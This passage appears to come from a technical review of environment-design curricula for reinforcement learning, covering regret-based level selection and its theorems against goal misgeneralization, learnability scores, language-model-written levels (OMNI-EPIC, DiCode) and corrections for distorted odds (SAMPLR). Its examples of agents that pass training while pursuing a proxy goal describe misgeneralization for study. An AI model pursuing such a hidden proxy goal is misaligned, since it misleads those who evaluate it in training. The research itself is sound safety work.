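Dennis and colleagues also prove a broader result about rules for ranking deterministic policies in a finite UPOMDP. If a rule never ranks a policy above one whose worst outcome is better than that policy's best, and treats policies with the same certain outcome as equal, then it is equivalent to maximizing expected return under some distribution of levels that depends on the policy. Anyone who picks a method for choosing levels therefore also picks a rule for deciding under ignorance, even if unintentionally.

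### Two theorems about proxy goals

A student could be competent in every level and still pursue the wrong goal without the training data revealing it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study this problem by comparing what two training objectives permit. They write Λ for a distribution over levels. The share of levels that are distinguishing by a margin C rises from α in training to β in deployment, and the rest are non-distinguishing. Because real training never finds a perfect policy, they allow it to stop at any policy within ε of the optimum.

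The theorem about maximum expected value assumes returns between 0 and 1. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and satisfies both of the following under the intended goal:

V(π; Λ_train) ≥ max over π′ of V(π′; Λ_train) − ε

V(π; Λ_deploy) < max over π′ of V(π′; Λ_deploy) − βC

If distinguishing levels are rare enough, a policy can perform well enough in training and still lose a substantial amount of return in deployment by pursuing the proxy goal.

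The proof constructs such a policy, which in the maze example is a mouse that always takes a shortest path to the corner and, when several are equally short, takes one that misses the cheese. In non-distinguishing mazes it loses nothing, because every optimal route to the corner is also optimal for the cheese. It loses at most 1 in distinguishing mazes, which make up a share α of training, so its average training loss is at most α and therefore at most ε. In deployment it loses more than C in a share β of the mazes.

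In the earlier example, where one maze in a thousand is distinguishing, the corner-seeking mouse passes training with ε = 0.001. If every maze in deployment is distinguishing, that mouse loses 0.66, the entire available return.

The theorem about minimax expected regret has a much stronger conclusion. Write G(π; Λ) for the expected regret of π on the distribution Λ. Suppose that π comes within ε of the smallest achievable worst-case regret:

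max over Λ of G(π; Λ) ≤ min over π′ of max over Λ of G(π′; Λ) + ε

Then, for every deployment distribution over Θ,

V(π; Λ_deploy) ≥ max over π′ of V(π′; Λ_deploy) − ε

A mouse that can see the whole maze can follow the shortest path to the cheese wherever the cheese is, so it can achieve zero regret in every maze, and the minimum on the right-hand side is zero. Any mouse within ε of that minimum has an expected regret of at most ε on every distribution of mazes, including the deployment distribution. When the mouse can see the level, expected regret is the expected return it fails to collect. A corner-seeking mouse is within ε of the minimum only if ε is at least 0.66, because the adversary can put all its weight on the maze where that mouse loses 0.66.

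α doesn't appear in this result. The usual generator might move the cheese out of the corner once in a billion mazes, and the guarantee would be the same, because the adversary may choose any distribution over Θ. The guarantee also covers distribution shifts that have nothing to do with proxy goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove the converse as well: a policy that comes within ε of optimal on every possible distribution must be within ε of minimizing worst-case regret. If the adversary finds only a distribution whose regret is within η of the worst, the bound weakens gradually, from ε to ε + η.

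The two theorems are not an even comparison, because ε measures different things in them. Under maximum expected value, it limits an average over levels, to which a rare maze contributes almost nothing. Under minimax expected regret, it limits the loss in every maze, which is a far more demanding target. The proof of the regret theorem therefore assumes a student that is good everywhere and concludes that it is good in deployment. The theorem identifies the right target, but experiments are needed to show whether any algorithm can reach it with reasonable resources. Experiments are also needed to show whether training will find the misgeneralizing policy that the expected-value theorem proves is possible.

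### Amplifying rare levels by replay and editing

The experiments use two algorithms that search for high-regret levels without PAIRED's learned adversary. The first, robust prioritized level replay (PLR), comes from *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021). It keeps a store of levels (4,096 in the mouse experiments). In some rounds, PLR draws new levels from the ordinary generator, lets the student attempt them without learning from them, and estimates the regret. In the other rounds, the student trains on levels from the store. PLR keeps the levels with the highest estimated regret and replaces the rest with new ones.

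Suppose α is 0.001 and the mouse has already mastered mazes with the cheese in the corner. A batch of 256 new mazes contains at least one distinguishing maze a little less than a quarter of the time. Under domain randomization, the mouse trains on that maze once and never sees it again. PLR stores the maze because its regret is far higher than that of the mastered mazes, and keeps replaying it until the mouse learns to find the cheese. PLR can do this without a description of the proxy goal because it only needs evidence that the mouse is losing return.

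ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels), from *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), adds random edits. After the student trains on a stored level, the algorithm makes altered copies, estimates their regret and keeps those with high regret. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) describes how this process turns simple levels into complex ones without a built-in measure of complexity. In the mouse's maze, an edit can add or remove a wall or move the mouse's starting square. These edits don't move the cheese, so if the original maze has its cheese away from the corner, all the copies do too, and one such maze found by chance can produce many distinguishing levels.

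Both algorithms carry the same kind of guarantee as PAIRED: if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, the student minimizes worst-case regret.

### Experiments in three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained mice in the corner maze, in the maze with a dish that usually holds the cheese, and in a maze called Keys and Chests. In Keys and Chests, the mouse earns reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so the mouse does best by collecting every key. The distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, and a mouse that has come to value keys for their own sake wastes time gathering more than it needs.

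The researchers varied α from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 as reference points, and tested the mice on distinguishing levels. Every method trained for 200 million steps in the cheese mazes and 400 million in Keys and Chests. The researchers compared two ways of estimating regret. The practical one assumes that the highest return the mouse has achieved in a level is the best possible. The other calculates the true maximum with a graph algorithm. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) treats that maximum as infeasible to calculate in complex environments.

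To train the intended goal, domain randomization needed about 10% distinguishing levels in both Keys and Chests and the corner maze, but 1% with the dish. Below those thresholds, the mice still did well on ordinary levels and reliably reached the corner or the dish in distinguishing ones, so they had the skill but were pursuing the wrong goal.

The regret-based methods needed fewer distinguishing levels. In the corner maze, all of them generalized correctly when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did at much lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret did well in all three worlds at every positive α tested. This is striking at α = 0.00001 because, by the reported settings, a 200-million-step run draws roughly 1.6 million random mazes, and only about 16 of them would be distinguishing. PLR with the practical estimate was generally the least robust of the regret-based methods. In Keys and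 Chests, where estimates of the best return were poor, ACCEL using those estimates did worse than domain randomization.

The researchers also counted the levels that each method selected. Except in that one failed case, the regret-based methods chose distinguishing levels more often than the generator supplied them, as the theory predicts. In a perfect implementation of minimax expected regret, α wouldn't matter, but the share of distinguishing levels among those selected still fell as α fell, and every method except ACCEL with exact regret failed when α was below some threshold.

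The regret-based methods took about twice as long per run as domain randomization (80 minutes instead of 40 in the cheese mazes) because they score extra levels, but the extra time doesn't explain the difference in results. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained domain randomization for longer in the dish maze, where it had done best. At α = 0.001, it gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. At lower values of α, it still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods had done after 200 million.

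Another experiment varied how many layers of the mouse's observation encoded the dish's position. The main experiments used six layers for the dish and only one for the cheese, which made the dish easier to learn. When each had one layer, all the methods were fairly robust, including domain randomization. Adding layers for the dish made domain randomization much worse but changed the regret-based methods little. A student's inductive biases can push it towards a proxy goal, and regret-based selection seems to offer some protection against this.

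### What happens when α is zero

PLR can replay only mazes the generator has produced, so with α = 0 its store never contains a distinguishing maze. The main version of ACCEL has the same limit because Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately restricted it to edits that leave the cheese where it is. In the least restricted of the other versions they tried, each batch of twelve edits ended by moving the cheese to a random square.

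That version filled its store with distinguishing levels and prevented goal misgeneralization even at α = 0, where the generator always put the cheese in the corner. The edits moved the cheese elsewhere, the corner-seeking mouse missed it, and the high regret kept those mazes in training. When edits instead moved the cheese out of the corner only as often as the generator placed it elsewhere, performance was worse than with edits that copied existing distinguishing levels.

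The regret theorem covers all of Θ, so an ideal adversary can choose a distinguishing level even if the generator never draws it. A practical algorithm needs a way to find that level. This was easy in the maze, because the cheese's position was already a parameter and moving it almost anywhere makes the level distinguishing. The experiment shows that regret can pick out such levels once random changes produce them, but not that random changes would produce them in a harder space.

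### More capable generators as better adversaries

Goal misgeneralization, like many safety concerns, gets worse as AI systems become more capable, because a more capable agent pursues the wrong goal more effectively. Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that regret-based training has an advantage here because the same progress that improves the student should also improve the adversary. The adversary can then detect or construct the rare situations in which the student's goal and the intended goal lead to different behavior.

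A language model that writes levels looks like a natural candidate. If the lever in the gate maze has always been in the room on the left, random edits might take a long time to expose a mouse that has learned only to go left. A language model given a log of the mouse's movements could detect the pattern and write a maze with the lever on the right. It could also invent a situation that the existing parameters don't cover.

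The experiments offer some support, since robustness broadly increased when the search was more flexible and regret was calculated more accurately. But neither improvement came from a more intelligent adversary. ACCEL makes random edits, and the researchers wrote the graph algorithm that calculates exact regret. Mediratta and colleagues provide the closest evidence on learned adversaries, and it is mixed. PAIRED's trained adversary did worse than random search plus replay until they stabilized it. A generator also has to target regret. The generator in *Agent World Model* received no information about the student, so a more capable model would have written better programs but still would not have been an adversary.

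### The assumptions behind the guarantee

Abdel Sadek and colleagues are explicit about what their results require:

- The set Θ is finite, as are the states and actions. The set of all programs isn't.
- The policy observes the level, so it can in principle act optimally in each one.
- Training can use distinguishing levels once the adversary has found them.
- The reward in those levels correctly favours the intended goal.

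The second assumption fails in many realistic settings, and they work out the consequences. For example, the mouse may reach a fork with the cheese at the end of one branch, but be unable to see which. If it guesses right, it arrives on move 3 and earns 0.9², or 0.81. If it guesses wrong, it has to turn back, so it arrives on move 7 and earns 0.9⁶, or 0.53. When the two positions are equally likely, the mouse's expected regret is half the difference, about 0.14, and no training can reduce it.

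That irreducible regret weakens the guarantee in other levels. If the fork is the worst case in Θ, a mouse can lose up to 0.14 of return in visible mazes without raising its worst-case regret. In the version of the theorem for partially observed levels, the bound on lost return grows from ε to ε + g, where g is the lowest achievable worst-case regret minus the lowest achievable regret in deployment. In this example, g is 0.14 for a deployment of visible mazes. In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) describe how learning stalls once the student reaches the lowest achievable worst-case regret. The adversary then samples only levels whose regret can't fall, although the student could still improve on others. The paper proposes a refinement of the objective, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a refinement like this, which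 goes on to reduce regret in the remaining levels, could restore the lost protection.

The third assumption is more plausible where simulators or world models can produce a very wide range of situations. If every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing, choosing levels by regret does not help. For that case, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to other remedies, such as an agent that recognizes unfamiliar situations and asks an expert what to do.

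They acknowledge that reward functions can be wrong in the unusual cases an adversary would seek out. The regret theorem holds for whatever reward the levels contain, so if a distinguishing maze mistakenly rewards the mouse for reaching the corner, minimizing regret will teach it to go there.

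## The case for choosing environments by learnability and interest

Regret is highest in solvable levels that the student always fails, but the student may not be able to learn anything from them yet. For example, a mouse that never opens the gate never earns the reward, so its learning algorithm has no success to reinforce. Some researchers therefore prefer levels that the student solves some of the time. When the levels are programs, a generator could write learnable but trivial ones forever, so these researchers also require a level to be worth learning and propose using a language model to judge this.

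### Levels the student sometimes solves

Suppose that a level pays only for reaching its goal, and that the student reaches it in a share p of its attempts. The level's learnability is

p(1 − p)

*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) took this score from earlier work by Tzannetos and colleagues. The factor p is the chance that an attempt gives the student a success to learn from, and 1 − p is the most its success rate could still rise, so their product roughly measures expected improvement. Tzannetos and colleagues showed that in two simple learning settings, always training on the level with the highest learnability gives the student the largest expected improvement at each step.

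| Success rate p | Learnability | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The regret column uses 1 − p, which is correct if success earns a reward of 1, rewards are not discounted, and some policy always succeeds. Learnability is then regret multiplied by p. Both scores are low for levels the student has nearly mastered, and they differ most on the hardest levels. A level that the student solves 5% of the time has almost the highest possible regret, but its learnability is the same as that of a level it solves 95% of the time.

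In the invented gate maze, the mouse succeeded in 3 of 16 attempts, which gives a learnability of about 0.15, so the maze is reasonable to train on. DeepSeek's filter applied the same logic to hard tasks by dropping those that the model never solved. Learnability is also easier to estimate in practice than regret, because it requires only some attempts by the student, not knowledge of the best achievable return.

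### Regret estimates that miss these levels

Since exact regret is usually unavailable, methods such as PLR and ACCEL rely on estimates. One common estimate, Maximum Monte Carlo, averages the following difference over the steps of an episode:

highest return so far in this level − return the student predicts from here

The other, positive value loss, averages the amounts by which outcomes exceed the student's predictions. Both therefore depend on how well the student predicts its own return.

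Poor predictions can badly distort the first estimate. If a mouse always earns 0.9 in a maze but predicts only 0.6, the estimate is 0.3 even if its regret is zero. If the mouse has never reached the cheese in another maze, its highest return there is 0, so the estimate can't be above zero even if its regret is large.

Rutherford and colleagues tested both estimates in JaxNav, a simulation in which a robot navigates to a goal using a laser range sensor. They took the best student that PLR had trained with Maximum Monte Carlo and collected 2,500 levels on which its success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1. When they ran the student on these levels again, Maximum Monte Carlo showed no correlation with learnability and a slight correlation with success rate. Positive value loss had a weak correlation with learnability, but it varied so much that levels the student had already mastered often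 scored as high as learnable ones. A method that uses either estimate can therefore devote much of its training to levels from which the student has nothing left to learn. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the student's predictions were poor because it could see so little of its surroundings.

With its default settings, the alternative method, Sampling for Learnability, draws 5,000 random levels, runs the student on each without training, and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. For the next 50 rounds, half of the training levels come from these 1,000 and half are new random ones. Then the algorithm repeats the process with another 5,000 levels.

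This method outperformed domain randomization, PLR and ACCEL in four settings: JaxNav with one robot, JaxNav with several robots, and two families of grid worlds. In JaxNav with several robots, the regret-based methods didn't even beat domain randomization. The extra attempts take computing time, so in two of the settings Rutherford and colleagues gave their method fewer training updates to make its running time match ACCEL's.

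These results are evidence against the estimates more than against regret itself. Selecting levels by regret worked well where Rutherford and colleagues could calculate it exactly. This agrees with Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mouse experiments, in which exact regret was more reliable than an estimate. The tests also cover only tasks with a clear success or failure, since p has no obvious meaning in a level that gives reward for partial progress.

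### Learnable but trivial

Learnability may be enough for choosing environments within a template, because the designer has already decided what can vary, but it leaves far too many candidates in a space of programs. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of kicking a ball into a goal at slightly different positions. If a robot scores half the time, moving the goal a centimetre to the left produces a new level with maximum learnability, and so does moving it another centimetre. The robot could train on such levels indefinitely and learn very little.

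When Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced OMNI (Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness) in 2023, they argued against writing a formula for what makes a level interesting, because algorithms that optimize such formulas tend to find degenerate ways of scoring well. For instance, if the formula rewards unfamiliar images, a screen full of random static could score highly. People can often recognize an interesting task without being able to define one. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that a language model picks up some of this judgment from its training on large amounts of human writing, so an algorithm can use the model to judge which tasks are interesting.

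OMNI chose from a narrow range of tasks. OMNI-EPIC adds "Environments Programmed in Code", so the language model writes the levels it judges interesting. The long-term goal is Darwin Completeness, the ability to generate any possible learning environment. OMNI-EPIC argues that a generator writing unrestricted Python could in principle reach this goal, because Python can express any computation. It also notes that this freedom makes selection harder, since a search through so many environments might produce trivial, repetitive or impossible tasks forever.

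### OMNI-EPIC's loop

The students are simulated robots modelled on R2-D2 from *Star Wars*, which can move forward or backward, turn, jump or do nothing. The loop's task archive starts with three descriptions: crossing a bridge with gaps, climbing stairs and kicking a ball into a goal.

1. **Retrieval.** The algorithm picks a task from the archive at random and retrieves the most similar ones, five that robots have learned and five that they have failed. It measures similarity by converting each task's description and code into a list of numbers and comparing the lists.
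2. **Description.** Claude 3 Opus reads these examples and describes a new task, which the prompt requires to be both learnable and interesting.
3. **Code.** The same model writes the environment in Python for PyBullet, an existing physics simulator. It writes the reward function and a separate success check as well. If the code crashes, the model gets up to five chances to fix it.
4. **Judgment.** GPT-4o compares the new task with the ten most similar tasks in the archive. If it finds the task uninteresting, the algorithm discards it.
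5. **Training.** A robot trains on the task for two million steps, which takes about an hour on two graphics processors. It starts with the policy of a robot that has already learned a similar task.
6. **Success check.** If the robot succeeds, the task joins the archive as learned. If it fails, the model can revise the environment, perhaps by removing obstacles, and the robot tries again. A task that still defeats the robot joins the archive as failed.

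The archive shows the generator roughly what the robots can do and gives the judge something to compare new tasks with. OMNI-EPIC relies on the model's judgment of learnability instead of calculating p(1 − p). The model receives both successes and failures and has to propose a task of intermediate difficulty.

The judge's standard is loose because its prompt defines a task as interesting if it meets any one of several conditions, including being novel, surprising, useful by human standards, fun to watch or not too easy. A task can therefore pass because it is fun to watch, even if the robot learns nothing useful from it.

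### What OMNI-EPIC produced

Faldor and colleagues first ran the loop for 200 iterations without training any robots, assuming success on every task. None of the three starting tasks had moving objects, but the generator soon added moving platforms, buttons, levers and obstacles. It also created tasks that involved fetching objects, delivering them to containers and searching a two-storey building. The run is good evidence that the loop produces varied tasks, but it did not test whether robots could learn them. One task requires the robot to pick up bricks and metal scraps on a construction site, although the robot can only push things.

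They then did five shorter runs with real training. In the run they describe in most detail, the robots learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the judge rejected one as uninteresting. After robots had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments, the generator combined the two, and a robot learned that task too. When a robot couldn't get through an obstacle course, the generator wrote an easier one with fewer obstacles. These counts rely on success checks that the model wrote, and 50 human evaluators agreed with the checks 72.7% of the time.

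Earlier tasks seemed to prepare the robots for later ones. On 25 generated tasks, robots that started from an existing policy learned a median of 63.2%, compared with 36.8% for robots that started from scratch with the same number of steps, though the confidence intervals overlap.

Faldor and colleagues removed the archive and interest in turn to measure the effect of each. In the runs without training, the complete system produced more varied tasks than either reduced version. Each version had only three runs, so all three runs of the complete system would show more variety than all three of a reduced version by chance one time in twenty. In the shorter runs with training, the differences in variety were not always statistically significant.

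For those shorter runs, they also counted the new tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard and that robots eventually solved. The complete system did better than both reduced versions. One form of this count included only tasks that a language model rated interesting, which favours a system that selects tasks in nearly the same way. But the complete system also did better without that condition, so its advantage doesn't come only from how the tasks were counted.

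Three further ablations used single runs:

| Change to the task generator | Tasks learned |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| No failed tasks among the examples | 7 |
| Examples chosen at random instead of by similarity | 5 |
| No request for learnable tasks | 0 |

The last row suggests that interest alone is a poor basis for choosing tasks, because a model asked only for interesting tasks wrote ones that no robot could learn. But the revised prompt also included a request for rich environments with many different objects, which probably also made the tasks harder.

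Faldor and colleagues acknowledge other limits. PyBullet restricts what the generator can build. The system might alternate between a few types of task that the judge keeps rejecting, although they think this is unlikely. Most importantly, each robot is trained for only one task, and they present no evidence that the robots generalize. OMNI-EPIC therefore shows that a language model can produce a varied series of learnable tasks, but it does not show that training on them makes a single student more capable.

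### Dreaming in Code

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (ICML 2026) tests whether training in generated programs can make a single student better at a different task. Its method, DiCode, trains the student for a fixed target environment, the game Craftax. In Craftax, a player gathers wood and stone, makes tools and armour, and fights through increasingly dangerous floors. Each achievement earns 1 to 8 points, and most of the valuable ones depend on earlier ones. Agents usually improve quickly at first and then stall.

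DiCode treats a level as a program drawn from the language model's conditional distribution:

(ρ, T, g) ~ P(· | c)

This is the generator distribution P(θ | c), where each level θ consists of a distribution ρ over starting states, a transition function T and a goal g. Because ρ is a distribution, one program can produce a different map in every episode.

The model writes Python for an interface with 15 functions for building the world and 12 adjustable rules, such as how much damage monsters do and how quickly the player gets hungry. The goal is a set of Craftax achievements, and the student earns a bonus for completing the set. This gives the model much more freedom than choosing a map, but it can't invent new mechanics.

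To make a new level, DiCode picks a parent level from its archive. A level is eligible if the student solves it at least half the time and any existing offspring are still too hard, with success rates below 25%. DiCode picks each eligible parent with probability proportional to its learnability. The language model reads the parent's description, the student's results on it and the student's success rate for each achievement in the real game. It then describes a new level, and a second call turns the description into code.

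One family of levels shows how this works. In level 112, the player starts with enough iron and coal for a suit of armour, next to a crafting table and a furnace, and has to make the armour and go down a ladder. Once the student could do this, the model wrote level 143, which takes away the iron, coal, table and furnace. In level 287, the player also has to defeat eight monsters before the ladder opens. In a later level, the player starts one floor down and has to fight a gnome warrior.

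About 60% of the generated programs pass a short test run. DiCode requests 12 programs whenever it needs 10, and fills any gaps with old levels. The original game always gets 20% of the training steps, and new and replayed levels share the rest.

### Results on Craftax

The generator was Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model. Each method trained for 2 billion steps with each of eight random seeds. On 1,024 unseen Craftax worlds, DiCode's students had a mean return of 48.55, about 17% higher than the best baseline's 41.59.

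The gains were largest in skills that depend on long preparation:

| Achievement | DiCode | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Make iron armour | 47% | 15% |
| Enter the Gnomish Mines | 32% | 9% |
| Defeat a gnome warrior | 15% | 0% |
| Defeat a gnome archer | 11% | 0% |
| Make a diamond sword | 6% | 3% |

The gnome results are the best argument for learnability over regret. A student that never reaches the gnomes has high regret there, but repeating the same situation wouldn't help it much. DiCode instead wrote levels that started the student closer to the fight with suitable equipment, and the student learned to win some of the time.

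The researchers then removed or weakened parts of the method, using five seeds for each version:

| Version | Mean return |
|---|---|
| Complete DiCode | 48.55 |
| Parents chosen at random | 46.44 |
| Generator with 80 billion parameters | 45.88 |
| Generator with 30 billion parameters | 44.38 |
| Generator sets goals only | 42.82 |
| No feedback to the generator | 41.12 |

In the last version, the model wrote full levels but received neither the parent level nor the student's results. This eliminated the entire gain, so free-form code alone was not enough. A generator that received feedback and could set goals, but could not change the starting state or rules, reached only 42.82, so feedback alone also achieved little. This experiment is some of the clearest evidence that free-form code and feedback work much better together.

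Choosing parents by learnability had a smaller effect on the average, adding about two points, but a large effect on the hardest skills. With random parents, the student's success rate fell from 14.7% to 0.6% against gnome warriors and from 11.2% to 0.1% against gnome archers.

The comparison with the baselines is less informative about how to choose levels. PLR and Sampling for Learnability could choose only among random seeds for Craftax maps, which change the terrain but not the rules, the starting equipment or the order in which skills become necessary. The best baseline, at 41.59, was training on the default game with no curriculum. Selecting by learnability therefore brought no benefit when all the available levels were equally far from what the student needed. None of the ablations replaced learnability with regret inside DiCode, so the experiment doesn't show which score would work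 better with a generator this flexible.

DiCode also took longer, at about 32 hours per run compared with about 9 hours for ordinary training with the same number of steps. Compiling new environment code took nearly half of the DiCode time, while waiting for the language model added only 1.9 hours.

### Levels that depend on luck

Suppose a language model writes a maze with two closed doors, where the cheese is hidden behind one of them at random in each episode. When the mouse opens one door, the other locks. However long a mouse trains, its success rate p stays at 0.5, the value at which learnability is highest. An algorithm that selects by learnability would therefore keep returning to this maze, although there is nothing in it to learn.

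The formula fails here because 1 − p measures the room for improvement only if perfect success is possible. Regret handles the maze correctly if the cheese's position is treated as random within the level. The best achievable success rate is then 0.5, so a mouse that succeeds half the time has zero regret.

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* acknowledges the problem. Craftax goals such as making iron armour depend mainly on skill, which limits the damage, but other environments may offer less protection. The paper suggests adding a measure of learning progress, the change in the student's success rate over time:

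learning progress = |p now − p earlier|

In the two-door maze, learning progress is zero. But the algorithm has to estimate both success rates from a limited number of attempts. If the mouse makes 16 attempts each time, the two estimates will differ by 0.14 on average through luck alone, which could be mistaken for real progress. With 400 attempts each time, the average difference falls to about 0.03, but the measurement takes much more computation. Using learning progress would probably reduce the problem, but the paper proposes it without testing it.

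### Whose idea of interest?

When a language model judges which tasks are interesting, its biases affect the training distribution. If it often selects bridges and moving platforms, the robots will train on many of them, and if it generates a narrow range of tasks, the curriculum will be narrow too. A task that people enjoy watching may not teach a robot the skills it needs in a factory or a hospital.

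Faldor and colleagues can't rule out that their generator reproduces environments from its training data. They argue that such environments would still be useful, and report that they searched online for the generated environments and didn't find them. They also expect the growing archive to push the model beyond familiar ideas, because each proposal must be new relative to everything the model has already made. But they use the same kind of model to judge novelty, so an environment may never enter the archive if it is new in a way the model fails to detect.

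DiCode avoids part of this problem by defining worth differently. It prompts the model to improve the student's performance in the original game and to look for the skill holding the student back. The model's preferences still affect which levels it writes, but the results on Craftax show whether those levels helped. OMNI-EPIC has no such external check. It aims more broadly for open-ended learning, and a check is hard to define because no single target environment represents everything a student might usefully learn.

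### No protection against the worst case

Neither learnability nor interest has a guarantee like the minimax regret theorem. This difference is especially important for proxy goals. A mouse that always runs to the corner never reaches cheese that lies elsewhere. In those mazes its regret may be 0.66, but its success rate p is 0, so learnability is 0, the same as in a maze with the cheese bricked up. An algorithm that selects by learnability would therefore tend to discard the levels that reveal that an agent has learned the wrong goal.

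Some randomness in the mouse's behaviour weakens this conclusion only slightly. If the mouse finds the cheese by chance in 2% of its attempts, the maze's learnability is about 0.02, while an ordinary maze that it solves half the time scores more than twelve times as high.

Rutherford and colleagues offer evidence of robustness, but no guarantee. They drew 10,000 random solvable levels, found the small percentage on which each student did worst, and tested the student on those levels again. Students trained by Sampling for Learnability did significantly better on their own worst levels than students trained by the other methods. This test is more demanding than an average over a few hand-designed mazes, but it can only detect failures on levels that the random generator produces. If the cheese leaves the corner once in a billion mazes, a sample of 10,000 will almost certainly contain no such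 maze.

A generator that writes programs could also create intermediate levels that lead up to the ones the student always fails. If the mouse ignores cheese on the far side of the maze, the generator could put the cheese one square from the corner, where the mouse will sometimes find it, and then gradually move it further away. DiCode took this approach with the gnomes. But the list of Craftax achievements includes defeating gnomes, so DiCode's generator could detect that the student was failing against them. If the cheese were always in the corner in the target game, the corner-seeking mouse would always succeed, and the generator would have no sign of a problem.

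DiCode reserves 20% of training steps for the original game. This keeps the student practising the task that its designers care about, even if the generated levels drift away from it, and gives the generator up-to-date results. It has a similar limit, though, because it can't reveal a wrong goal that the original game also rewards. Designers also need a target environment that they can run during training, and they need to know that it resembles the situations the student will face later.

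## The case for matching the environments an agent will meet

When a student can't see a fact that matters in its level, its best action depends on how likely that fact is. An algorithm that picks levels for their regret or learnability also changes how often such facts hold, so it can teach the student the wrong odds. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) showed in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* that this can make a student perform worse in ordinary use, and they proposed a correction that still lets the algorithm choose hard levels.

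### Two boxes and a hidden switch

Suppose a maze ends at two closed boxes, and the mouse may open only one. When a hidden switch is on, the left box contains cheese worth 1 and the right box is empty. When it is off, the left box is empty and the right box contains cheese worth 2. The switch is on in 90% of the mazes the mouse will meet in use, but in only 50% of the generated mazes.

| Average return | Generated mazes | Mazes in use |
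|---|---|---|
| Action A: open the left box | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Action B: open the right box | 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 |

A mouse that learns perfectly from the generated mazes opens the right-hand box, and in use it earns 0.2 instead of 0.9. It pursues the intended goal competently but has learned the wrong odds, so more training on the same mazes won't help.

A curriculum can create those odds by itself. If the switch is on 90% of the time at first and the mouse always opens the left box, the mouse succeeds 90% of the time. An algorithm that aims for a 50% success rate, where learnability peaks, can reach it by turning the switch off more often. *GenEnv* (2025) uses the agent's recent performance to steer a language-model generator towards a target range of difficulty, so it could distort the odds in the same way.

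Selecting by regret also distorts the odds. If each level fixes the switch, opening the left box has a regret of 2 when the switch is off, and opening the right box has a regret of 1 when it is on. At equilibrium, the adversary turns the switch on in two thirds of mazes, and the mouse opens the left box one time in three. This gives the lowest possible worst-case regret, 2/3, but in use the mouse earns only about 0.43, which is 0.47 less than it would earn by always opening the left box. The regret guarantee for partially observed levels allows a loss this large.

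### Deriving the corrected objective

Jiang and colleagues call a fact "aleatoric" if the student can't determine it from its experience so far, either because the fact is random or because finding out would be impractical. They call the distortion "curriculum-induced covariate shift."

Let h stand for the hidden facts and τ for everything the student has observed and done so far. From that point on, the value of a policy π in use is

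U(π | τ) = Σₕ P_use(h | τ) × U(π | τ, h)

The last factor is the return the policy would get if the hidden facts were h, and it is the same in training and in use. Only the weights can differ. By Bayes' rule,

P_use(h | τ) ∝ P_use(h) × P(τ | h)

A curriculum replaces P_use(h) with its own frequencies. This affects the student even if it never calculates these probabilities, because it learns from average outcomes across levels that have looked the same so far, and the curriculum determines the mix of those levels.

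If τ reveals h with certainty, P(τ | h) is zero for every other value of h and the frequencies stop mattering, provided that training includes every case that occurs in use. Even an imperfect clue can be enough. Suppose a light shows the switch's position correctly 85% of the time. When it shows "off", the probability that the switch is on is 15% given the generated frequencies and 61% given the real ones. The left box is the better choice only when this probability is above two thirds, so the mouse should open the right box in both cases. When the light shows "on", the left box is better under both sets of frequencies. If the light is correct only 70% of the time, the probabilities after "off" are 30% and 79%, so the mouse trained on generated mazes again opens the right box when it should open the left.

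The simplest remedy is to draw h from P_use in every training level and let the curriculum control everything else. Jiang and colleagues call this naive grounding. This is enough for the two boxes, because the switch affects nothing until the last move. But if h is ice on a road, the algorithm can no longer give a driving student extra practice on ice.

The corrected objective therefore separates how often the student practises a situation from how it evaluates its choices there. If D is the distribution of histories that the curriculum produces, the student maximizes

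U_D(π) = E over τ ~ D of [U(π | τ)]

The curriculum can change D, but the value inside the brackets still uses P_use. Since a policy can respond to each history separately, the best action after a skid doesn't depend on how often skids occur in training. So a policy that maximizes U_D is optimal for the real frequencies after every history that D includes.

### Training on fictitious transitions

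Jiang and colleagues implemented this objective in SAMPLR (Sample-Matched PLR), a modification of prioritized level replay. At each step in a stored level, SAMPLR does the following:

1. It calculates how likely each hidden fact is, given the history and the real frequencies.
2. It draws hidden facts from that distribution and puts them into a second simulator, which it sets to the same physical state as the first.
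3. It carries out the student's action in the second simulator, and the student learns from the resulting reward and next state.
4. It continues the episode in the original level.

In their driving experiment, the share of icy tiles on each track follows a Beta(1, 15) distribution, which has a mean of 1/16. If the car has crossed 20 tiles and 10 were icy, the expected share for the rest of the track is (1 + 10)/(16 + 20), or about 31%. The second simulator makes that share of the tiles ahead icy on average, even if the curriculum has covered most of the real track in ice.

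Jiang and colleagues consider a student whose U_D on its highest-regret levels is within ε of the best possible. They prove that this student is also within ε of optimal on every level that can occur in use, when the real frequencies determine the value of its choices. Sampling levels directly from P_use guarantees only good average performance. As with the minimax regret theorem, training may not reach the target the proof assumes.

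### Experiments with fruit and black ice

In the fruit experiment, the student crosses up to eight rooms, kicking down locked doors, and then eats either an apple or a banana. The apple is correct in 70% of levels and gives a reward of 3 when correct, while the banana is correct in the other 30% and gives a reward of 10. Always choosing the banana gives an average reward of 3.0, compared with 2.1 for always choosing the apple.

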